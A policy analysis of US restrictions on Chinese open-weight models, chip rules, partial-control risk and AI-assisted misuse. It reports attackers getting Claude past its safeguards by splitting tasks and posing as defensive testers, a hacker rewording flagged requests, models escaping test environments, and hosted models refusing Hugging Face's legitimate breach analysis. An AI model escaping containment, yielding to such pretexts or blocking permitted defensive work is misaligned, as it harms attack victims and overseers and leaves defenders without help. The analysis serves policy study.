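American officials had discussed restrictions since 2025, and the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 strengthened the case for them. The Decoder, citing Axios, listed three options: putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and requiring American companies that host Chinese models to meet security requirements and accept liability. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reported that the White House preferred to ban particular models. In August, officials left Chinese open models out of the government's voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

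The measures that took effect apply to the government's own computers and suppliers. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) points out that every restriction Congress had enacted by September worked through government purchasing, and suggests that a true ban on downloads might be unlawful. One obstacle is that the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked an attempt to ban TikTok.

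The Department of Homeland Security issued the broadest order on 24 July 2026 and made it public on 19 October. It requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. It also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek, which matters because a business can retrain an open model and sell it under another name. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into what they and their subcontractors use, and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Private companies may otherwise keep using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

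Even within the government, the order covers only one developer, although Reuters had found in September that a federal website was running a model from Alibaba. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reported the department's fears that DeepSeek could pass sensitive data to China or contain malware. The fear about data applies mainly to DeepSeek's hosted service, since a copy on an agency's isolated server sends nothing to the developer.

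Two House committee chairmen want to go further. Their inquiry began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and Anysphere built its own coding model on a version of Kimi. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations in November, including a ban on Chinese models in all federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also conceded that it is hard to track how widely American companies use these models.

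The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that officials had discussed requiring companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. This would be milder than a new restriction, and officials hoped embarrassment would discourage companies from using the models.

| Measure | Who it reaches | Position in early December 2026 |
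|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek from Pentagon systems | The military | Enacted in December 2025 |
| DHS order against DeepSeek | Civilian agencies and their contractors | In force since 24 July |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure | Agencies, contractors, utilities and similar businesses | Recommended in November |
| Public disclosure | Companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion |
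| Sanctions or export blacklisting | Chinese developers | Threatened, not imposed |
| Security duties and liability for hosting | American hosts | Considered, not adopted |
| Bans on particular models | Hosts and business users | Considered, not adopted |

Putting Moonshot on the Commerce Department's Entity List, an export blacklist, would not in itself stop Americans from using weights the company had already published. The list restricts what Americans may send to the foreign companies on it.

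Threats can deter a host even where no rule applies. Sharma reports that in 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI service that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Other hosts would probably be harder to deter, because a government project is about the easiest to embarrass.

### Model hubs

A hub can remove a model or require people to request access to it. Hugging Face lets developers require users to log in, share their contact details and sometimes wait for approval before downloading a model. This discourages people who don't want to give their name, but it does little against someone who gives a false one or finds a leaked copy, as people did with LLaMA.

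Removing a model from a hub also leaves copies behind. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used image models. Other users had saved the files, and a copy was soon available on the same site. When Civitai banned models of real people, many of the models also reappeared on Hugging Face. A hub can try to block re-uploads by comparing the hashes of new files with the hashes of files it has removed, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so the altered file will not match.

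How well removal works depends heavily on file size. Suppose a volunteer wants to send a model to 1,000 people and pays 5 cents per gigabyte. A typical add-on for imitating one person's face might take up 0.2 gigabytes, so sending it would cost $10. Sending Kimi K3, which takes up 1,560 gigabytes, would cost $78,000. BitTorrent can spread that cost among the downloaders, but each needs room for the file and must leave a computer running to pass it on. Hubs therefore matter most for the largest models and least for the small ones that people use to make fake nudes.

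No single country controls all the large hubs, either. Hugging Face is American, while Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, from China. An American order could make Chinese models harder to find for people who know only Hugging Face, but a developer who builds on Qwen would quickly find it on ModelScope.

### Why governments can count the chips for training

Training a leading model takes so much calculation that many chips have to work together for months. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. A single H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed for this work, would need about 460 years. A developer who wants the model within six months therefore needs more than 900 H100s, fast links between them and a building that can supply the power. Nvidia sells most such chips, and each large order leaves invoices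 and shipping records.

Using a small model takes very little computation by comparison. A model does roughly two calculations per weight for each token it generates, so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 7 billion weights takes 1.4 × 10¹³ calculations. The same H100 can do that in less than a tenth of a second. An ordinary laptop can do it in a minute or two, so a government that wanted to control this kind of use through hardware would have to control laptops.

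Chip controls can slow the arrival of new large models. But they have almost no effect on the use of small models that people already have, and they cannot stop people from removing a model's safeguards, because both take few chips.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

American rules restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting this, which took effect three days later. The rule applies to access by companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A supplier or data centre needs a licence if it knows that covered chips will give such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*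 (2026) explains that this limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work.

The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

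On the assumptions above, 760 chips could train a model the size of Kimi K2.5 in about seven months. They would need about two years for the largest Chinese training runs, which ChinaTalk put at around 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A company that stays under the limit can still produce a strong model, but only slowly, and with little capacity left for the experiments that normally precede a training run.

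The rule makes data centres responsible for knowing their customers. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre serves Chinese-owned companies, directly or through an intermediary, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also covers anyone who uses rented chips to train a model for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports.

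Its legal basis is uncertain, like that of the June order against Anthropic. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. American chip policy has also changed direction within the year. In January, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some chips to China itself, by promising to consider applications case by case, subject to a cap on volume.

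### Has the supply of open models slowed?

Reuters reported in late November that Z.ai had missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion weights, and that the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months or so to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, in which case Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027. The report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the two companies.

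The chip rule can't explain much of the delay so far. It had been in force for only a week, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that data centres already serving Chinese customers had until 17 February 2027 to get permission. One of Reuters' sources blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate for K4 is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off. The clearest sign that the rule is already having an effect is that Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

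If the report is right about distillation, a control on hosted models has slowed the production of open ones. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, up from 16 million in February. But Moonshot has reportedly started to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. If it uses a model that Meta has published for download, no host can detect or block the copying. Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3's gains and attributes them to changes in the model's design.

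Chinese developers differ in how much they depend on Nvidia chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to use its Ascend chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but he expects China's industry to become harder to put pressure on later.

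Chip shortages may even have encouraged companies to publish their weights. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that Moonshot lacked the chips to serve Kimi K2 at a reasonable speed. Because the weights were public, foreign companies with plenty of Nvidia chips could host it instead.

### Smuggling, efficiency and scattered training

Smuggling is one way Chinese developers get round the controls. Mint reported that banned chips worth $1 billion had entered China in about three months of 2025. Assuming $50,000 per chip, that is 20,000 chips, or 26 times the new rule's threshold even if each were no better than an H100. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026)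 reported suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Such large shipments leave traces, but these are of little use unless officials investigate them.

Efficiency gains weaken any fixed limit. If developers halved the computation needed for a given level of ability, the 760 chips that could train a K2.5-sized model in seven months would reach the same level in three and a half. When Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November, it claimed that a new design let a model with 750 billion weights match others with two to three trillion. American developers can adopt similar methods, so efficiency may do more to bring dangerous abilities within reach of smaller budgets than to close the gap between China and the United States.

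A developer might also spread training over many small sites. Normally the chips exchange updates after every training step, which requires very fast links. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. This cut communication about 500-fold in their tests, so ordinary internet connections could carry it.

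In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens with chips on three continents. Training took 6 × 10²² calculations by the usual rule of thumb, about a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. The gap has probably narrowed since. The November rule covers the technique in principle, because sites that share a workload count as linked. But an operator who rents out 100 chips may not know that its customer is renting 100 more in each of ten other places.

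Hiding the sites would still leave the company exposed. Somebody has to pay for hundreds of chips, and an established developer invites questions if it publishes a model that needed far more computing power than it is known to have. An anonymous group would have less to fear but would find it harder to raise the money.

### Barriers that don't depend on the model

Some harms require the wrongdoer to obtain something that AI can't supply. A person who wants to build a virus needs DNA and usually has to buy it from a company that makes it to order. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the industry's main screening group have claimed to hold about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make DNA to order.

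Suppliers' screening of DNA orders can fail. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. AI may make disguise easier. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that screening programs had missed many toxins whose sequences AI had rewritten. Updated versions of the programs caught about 97 per cent of the rewritten toxins most likely to work. All suppliers could install this update, whoever held the AI model. However, laboratory machines that print DNA could let some buyers avoid the suppliers altogether.

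For hacking, the later barrier is repairing the software. A fix works against every attacker, but only on machines whose owners install it. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed the flaw that the WannaCry attack later exploited. Two months after the fix, the attack still disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, largely because they had not updated their computers. Models such as GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into a working attack, which leaves owners less time to install it.

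Scammers need to receive money, so banks and payment firms can stop a fraud even if no AI model refused to help with it. They check the identity of people who open accounts, and can delay suspicious transfers. But in 2024 the news site 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a picture of a fake identity card, which it had bought for $15 from a site that claimed to use AI. Since October 2024 Britain has required payment firms to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000. The firms therefore lose money when their checks fail, whatever tool the scammer used.

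The last control is legal liability. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make child abuse images. The model's developer could not have seen what he was doing, but prosecutors say he sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported him. A judge later dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand.

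| Harm | Barrier after the model has done its work | How someone can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Building a virus | DNA screening, and the need for laboratory skill | Unscreened suppliers, disguised orders, own equipment |
| Breaking into a network | Software repair, the victim's own defences | Unrepaired machines, unknown flaws |
| Fraud | Identity checks and delayed payments | False documents, other people's accounts |
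| Spreading a fake nude | Removal by platforms, prosecution | Private messages, anonymous accounts |
| Making abuse images for private use | Almost none | Nobody else need see them |
| Surveillance by a government | Courts and the press, where they are independent | The government controls the cameras and the police |

Nothing reliably stops the last two harms at a later stage. The police will usually find privately kept abuse images only by chance. A government that uses a downloaded model and its own cameras to identify protesters in a crowd can write the law that would otherwise restrain it.

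## Which safety measures fail if some copies escape control?

One person releasing a virus could start a pandemic, so a control that stops nearly everybody may still fail. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, sets out this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). AI may soon make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new virus. There are enough terrorists that some will try, existing defences can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people.

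Some people in AI safety conclude that governments must keep capable AI models out of public hands indefinitely. Others argue from the same premises that control is pointless, because some copies will always get out. Both groups assume that partial control does very little to prevent a harm that one person can cause alone.

### What one escaped copy does to the risk

An invented example shows when that assumption holds. Imagine that 10,000 people have unrestricted access to a dangerous model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in any given year. If *p* is each person's chance and *N* is the number of people, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is

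1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Controls that stop 90 per cent of these people leave 1,000 with access and cut the yearly risk to about 1 per cent, while controls that stop 30 per cent leave it at about 6.8 per cent. The risk falls roughly in proportion to the number of people stopped, even though one person is enough to cause the disaster.

| Chance of at least one disaster | No controls | 30% stopped | 90% stopped |
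|---|---|---|---|
| In one year | 9.5% | 6.8% | 1% |
| In ten years | 63% | 50% | 9.5% |
| In one year, if each person's chance were 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 63% |

Partial control is not enough in the last row, where the model makes a disaster so easy that many of the 10,000 would cause one. Stopping a third of them barely changes the chance of a disaster, and stopping nine-tenths still leaves one more likely than not.

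Partial control can also fail when a few people pose most of the danger. The yearly risk would be about the same if ten of the 10,000 people each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster and the rest had none. Stopping only those ten would remove the whole risk, so a control that stopped 90 per cent of the group but missed them would achieve nothing. Since determined people are the most likely to find a way round a control, it probably stops a smaller share of dangerous users than of all users.

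The calculation also assumes that the people stopped by a control can't get the model another way. If one of the 1,000 who get through posts a copy without safeguards on a model hub, the 9,000 who were stopped can download it, and the yearly risk returns to 9.5 per cent. A leak matters less when using the copy requires a server that few people own, or laboratory skill that people can't get from a file.

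Partial control still reduces harms that add up across many users. If 10,000 people would each make fake nudes of two colleagues a year, stopping 30 per cent of them spares 6,000 victims a year, whatever the other 70 per cent do. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, compares a ban on dangerous open models to gun control, which he says has greatly improved public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison suits fake nudes, fraud and most hacking better than it suits a pandemic virus.

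### How much coverage each measure needs

Safety measures differ in whom they have to reach, so escaped copies weaken some of them much more than others.

| Measure | Whom it has to reach | Effect of escaped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The attacker, at some point in the work | Misses anyone who works only on a local copy |
| Refusals | Every model capable enough for the task | A determined user picks the model that doesn't refuse |
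| User checks | Everyone who wants an ability that open models lack | Lose their value as open models catch up |
| Pauses in development | The few developers who can train leading models | Little, unless one of those developers carries on |
| Safeguards against loss of control | Anyone running a model capable enough to do serious damage by itself | Depends on how capable such a model has to be |

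Monitoring can expose a whole project even if the attacker uses a hosted model for only one difficult step. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, but Anthropic learned of it because the consultant had used Claude for the programming. Anthropic could ban his account but could not switch off the system. If he had used a local model for the programming too, Anthropic would not have seen any of the work.

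Refusals need to cover more of the available models than any other safety measure does. Someone who wants forbidden instructions can try one model after another until one answers, so refusals stop that person only if every sufficiently capable model refuses. They still stop people who give up after the first refusal.

Checks on who may use a hosted model restrict access only to abilities that no downloadable model has. Toh and Jain propose letting anyone use weak models anonymously, requiring registration for stronger ones, and reserving the most capable for vetted organisations. If downloadable models are four to eight months behind hosted ones, such checks restrict access to each new ability for roughly that long, and after that mainly inconvenience honest users.

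A pause in development has to bind only the few developers with enough chips to train a leading model, not the people who use models. But it has to bind nearly all of those developers. If the closed laboratories stopped for six months and the open ones carried on, the best public models could catch up with the best private ones, unless the open laboratories had depended on copying the closed models' answers. A pause also does nothing about abilities that public models already have.

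### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operator's wishes and the operator can't stop it. Unlike in misuse, the operator is usually not trying to defeat the safeguards. A company that runs an open model to answer its customers has no reason to remove training that keeps the model from breaking into other computers. MacCarthy therefore argues that governments should test open models as strictly as closed ones, since ordinary use of either could go wrong. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, for example, got out of a badly configured security test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no reason to test its downloadable successor less strictly.

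He also cites researchers who found that the open model Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Several of the more serious incidents he lists involved closed models, which shows that hosting a model does not by itself keep it under control. A host has logs and an off switch, but a local copy has them only if its operator sets them up. Regulators also learn less from testing open models than from testing hosted ones because, as Toh and Jain point out, the results of a safety test on the original model do not carry over to the versions that other people make from it.

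How widely these safeguards must be applied depends on which models are dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the closed laboratories are about six months ahead, so their models, if safe, could warn of the danger from open ones and help people prepare. On this view, safeguards at a handful of companies would provide most of the protection. The essay concedes that nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe. But if a model could copy itself to other machines and earn money to pay for them well before it matched the best closed models, every operator would need safeguards, including careless operators and those who remove safeguards on purpose.

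### Evidence from real attacks

The best-documented AI-assisted attacks ran on hosted models. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to GTG-1002, a group it believes the Chinese state sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and built a program that fed Claude small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. The group told Claude that it worked for a security company doing defensive tests. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value.

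Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. The safeguards trained into Claude failed to prevent the attack, but Anthropic detected it through monitoring and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and warning the organisations affected.

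By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every kind of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working, from state agencies to individuals. Free programs such as PentAGI now supply much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build around the model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers scored each account on the person behind it, how much Claude had helped and the damage done or possible. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The figures also don't describe all hackers who use Claude, because the researchers picked accounts with enough detail to analyse.

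Hosts can also miss an attack almost completely. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He wasn't very skilled, and even edited his CV, which included his full name, on a server he had hacked. He told the models he had permission for the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Investigators learned the details when somebody gave them a copy of his files from the hacked server. Such evidence doesn't depend on a host, so it could also expose someone who used a local model.

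Uren thinks the same hacker could now get as far with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer, though this is his judgement rather than a test result. He also wrote that open models speed up the work of skilled hackers but can't run a whole campaign from a simple request. Kimi K3, released a month later, completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Anthropic found that open models performed worse than its best models in simulated weapons and intelligence work, but were often still capable enough to cause concern.

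Much less is known about how criminals use open models. The clearest cases are the abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation finds and the hackers whom CrowdStrike caught using a DeepSeek model. Hosts see only their own customers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched.

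This bias could reverse the apparent pattern. If investigators noticed half of all attacks made with hosted models but only one in 50 of those made with local models, 100 known hosted cases would imply 200 attacks, and five known local cases would imply 250. Nobody knows the detection rates, so the published cases show what AI-assisted attacks look like but not which kind of model attackers prefer.

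### A laboratory trial with beginners

For biological weapons, researchers have to rely on experiments because there are too few real cases to study. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop such weapons. Those tests mostly measured the models' knowledge, but growing a virus also takes practical skill.

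*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with the practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

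Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. The difference is well within the range expected by chance. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

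Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In growing cells, the easiest of the central tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just small enough to be explained by chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI made success less likely) to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

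In the earlier example, if each person's yearly chance of causing a disaster without AI were 1 in 100,000, multiplying it by the estimate of 1.4 would raise the overall risk from 9.5 to about 13 per cent, and multiplying it by the estimate of 2.62 would raise it to 23 per cent. These figures assume that the help people got with single tasks would carry over to a whole project, which the trial did not test. Participants never had to combine the tasks, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to find.

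Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. The researchers also suggest that experts may get more out of AI than beginners, because they can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. If so, we can learn little from the trial about the few trained people who may pose most of the danger.

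Because the trial used older models, it is useful for judging copies that are already public. Participants could use Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, roughly matches those models in general ability, though perhaps not in biology. A home computer may therefore now be able to give beginners about as much help as they received in the trial. The trial doesn't show how much Kimi K3 or later models could help them.

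### What a few months' warning allows

Toner answers the single-actor argument by proposing to use the time before a dangerous ability becomes public. She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models of the day and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner make smallpox. The most advanced models get more expensive to train, so only a few companies can make them, but the cost of matching a fixed ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Trying to control a fixed ability for ever would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

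She calls the adaptation period an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to spend it building defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given ability does once it has spread.

A lag of four to eight months is much more useful for putting existing defences in place than for inventing new ones. A software company can find and fix many flaws in that time, although hospitals and utilities may take longer to install the fixes. A government could buy masks, or suppliers of made-to-order DNA could update their screening. A new type of vaccine that works against many viruses, also on Toner's list, would take years.

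Preparation can start earlier, though, if people can see an ability coming. In 2025, Toner thought it was already clear that models would soon help beginners create known viruses, and that governments should therefore not wait for proof. She also supports keeping new abilities private for a while to lengthen the buffer. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept that such delays can help defenders. But they put the delay at a few months at most and call a strategy built on it brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could end the delay. They would rather invest in defences that work wherever an attack comes from.

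Astral Codex Ten suggests that small AI-assisted attacks would probably come before catastrophic ones and push governments to act, because AI would probably make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. The essay acknowledges that bioterrorism may be too rare to provide this warning. If attempts came at random about once a year and AI went from slightly useful to catastrophic in six months, there would be a 61 per cent chance of no attempt in those six months. A ban adopted after a small attack would also leave every model already published in circulation.

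Toner accepts that her approach could fail. The buffer could be too short, or a new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She is even less hopeful about loss of control, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than people.

### How much does one more release add?

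The argument so far concerns the total danger from models outside anyone's control. A developer deciding whether to publish a particular model faces a narrower question, which is how much that model would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk and propose a method for assessing it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

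1. State who might do what harm, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Provide evidence of how much the open model adds.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues examined research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, hacking and fake nudes, and found that most studies had not shown how much open models added to the risk. They think this explains part of the disagreement over open models, since researchers were working on different steps of assessing the risk without saying so. For example, a study might show that a model can produce instructions for making a virus, but not whether a search engine would have been just as useful.

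How much risk publishing a model's weights adds depends on what people could already do with hosted models. The laboratory trial compared AI with the internet, so it measured what AI adds. Measuring what publication adds would require a third group using hosted models with their safeguards on. A model without safeguards may have given little extra help to the hacker who broke into 14 companies, because the hosted models had raised only ten objections in more than 1,000 sessions. Publication could add much more for a buyer of virus instructions whom a host would have refused, banned and reported.

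The answer also changes as models improve. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that using AI to find software flaws added little risk, because automatic tools for this already existed. GLM-5.3 has since turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, so the assessment would need repeating for the models of 2026.

The main objection to judging releases this way is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If each new model raises the risk by 5 per cent over the models already available, no single release looks alarming, but 14 releases nearly double the risk (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98). A dozen companies could publish that many in a year. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning when they tested gpt-oss.

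One remedy is to measure every model against a fixed starting point, such as the tools people had before any capable open model existed, so that small increases can't add up unnoticed. But a developer whose model exceeds the limit can fairly say that withholding it would achieve little, since anyone refused access could use a rival's model that is almost as good. A fixed limit therefore works only if it also binds rivals and takes effect before any of them publishes a model that exceeds it.

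## Would restricting open models make AI safer?

A limit on open models that bound every developer would reduce the supply of dangerous models, but it could make people less safe in other ways. Users might move to unmonitored services, defenders and researchers might lose tools they need, and a few companies might gain too much power. How serious these risks are depends partly on whether a government stops companies from publishing new weights or stops people from using weights that are already public.

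### Where users go when they lose access

Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative would push people towards informal channels, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western regulation, all of which are harder to inspect. If governments also subsidised access to monitored cloud services, more people would use those instead. Gomes accepts that people who specifically want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere.

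The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using banned public AI tools. Both show that people evade rules, but the smugglers were evading hardware controls and the employees were probably using hosted chatbots, so neither shows what people would do if a government restricted open models.

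Figures from OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models, look more relevant. Dawn reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 per cent in January 2026 to 33 per cent in June, and linked growing interest in open models to Washington's restrictions on closed ones. But the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 came on 12 June, so it can explain at most the last three weeks of the fall. Dawn also mentioned the rising cost of closed models, and Z.ai released the cheap and capable GLM-5.2 in mid-June.

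A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less use. If total traffic on OpenRouter grew by two-thirds between January and June, the three companies processed as much text in June as in January, even though their share fell from 55% to 33%. Developers who switched models on OpenRouter moved from one host to another, so a company could still log and filter their requests, though the new host may have checked them less carefully.

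The June order also restricted closed models. Restricting open ones could have the opposite effect and send many lawful users to OpenAI or Anthropic, where their use would be more visible. The OpenRouter figures suggest that developers readily change models for better prices or quality, but they don't show that restricting open weights would drive use underground.

Displacement is a serious objection to one country banning the use of models that people everywhere can already download. It is a weaker objection to several countries jointly stopping publication, because nobody can switch to an unreleased model. Developers could then try to train models secretly, but training runs spread across many sites, such as INTELLECT-1's, have been far smaller than those behind the leading models.

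### What Hugging Face needed in July 2026

The best-known case of a defender relying on an open model is Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company wanted AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried hosted models, but they blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

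This confirms the main claim, though some retellings go further. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the breach as well as respond to it. In its own account, Hugging Face says a language model helped raise the alarm but doesn't name it, and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Those models refused "a large part of that work", so they may have done some of it.

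Restricting open models would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's own models carried it out. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for an internal test, and one was a prototype it never meant to release (OpenAI, 2026). A ban on businesses using Chinese models would have stopped Hugging Face from using the model it chose.

Trusted access, where a host checks who a defender is and then relaxes its filters for security work, might have been an alternative. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes the programme as it stood in July, and *Cyber Verification Program* describes the version that replaced it in October.

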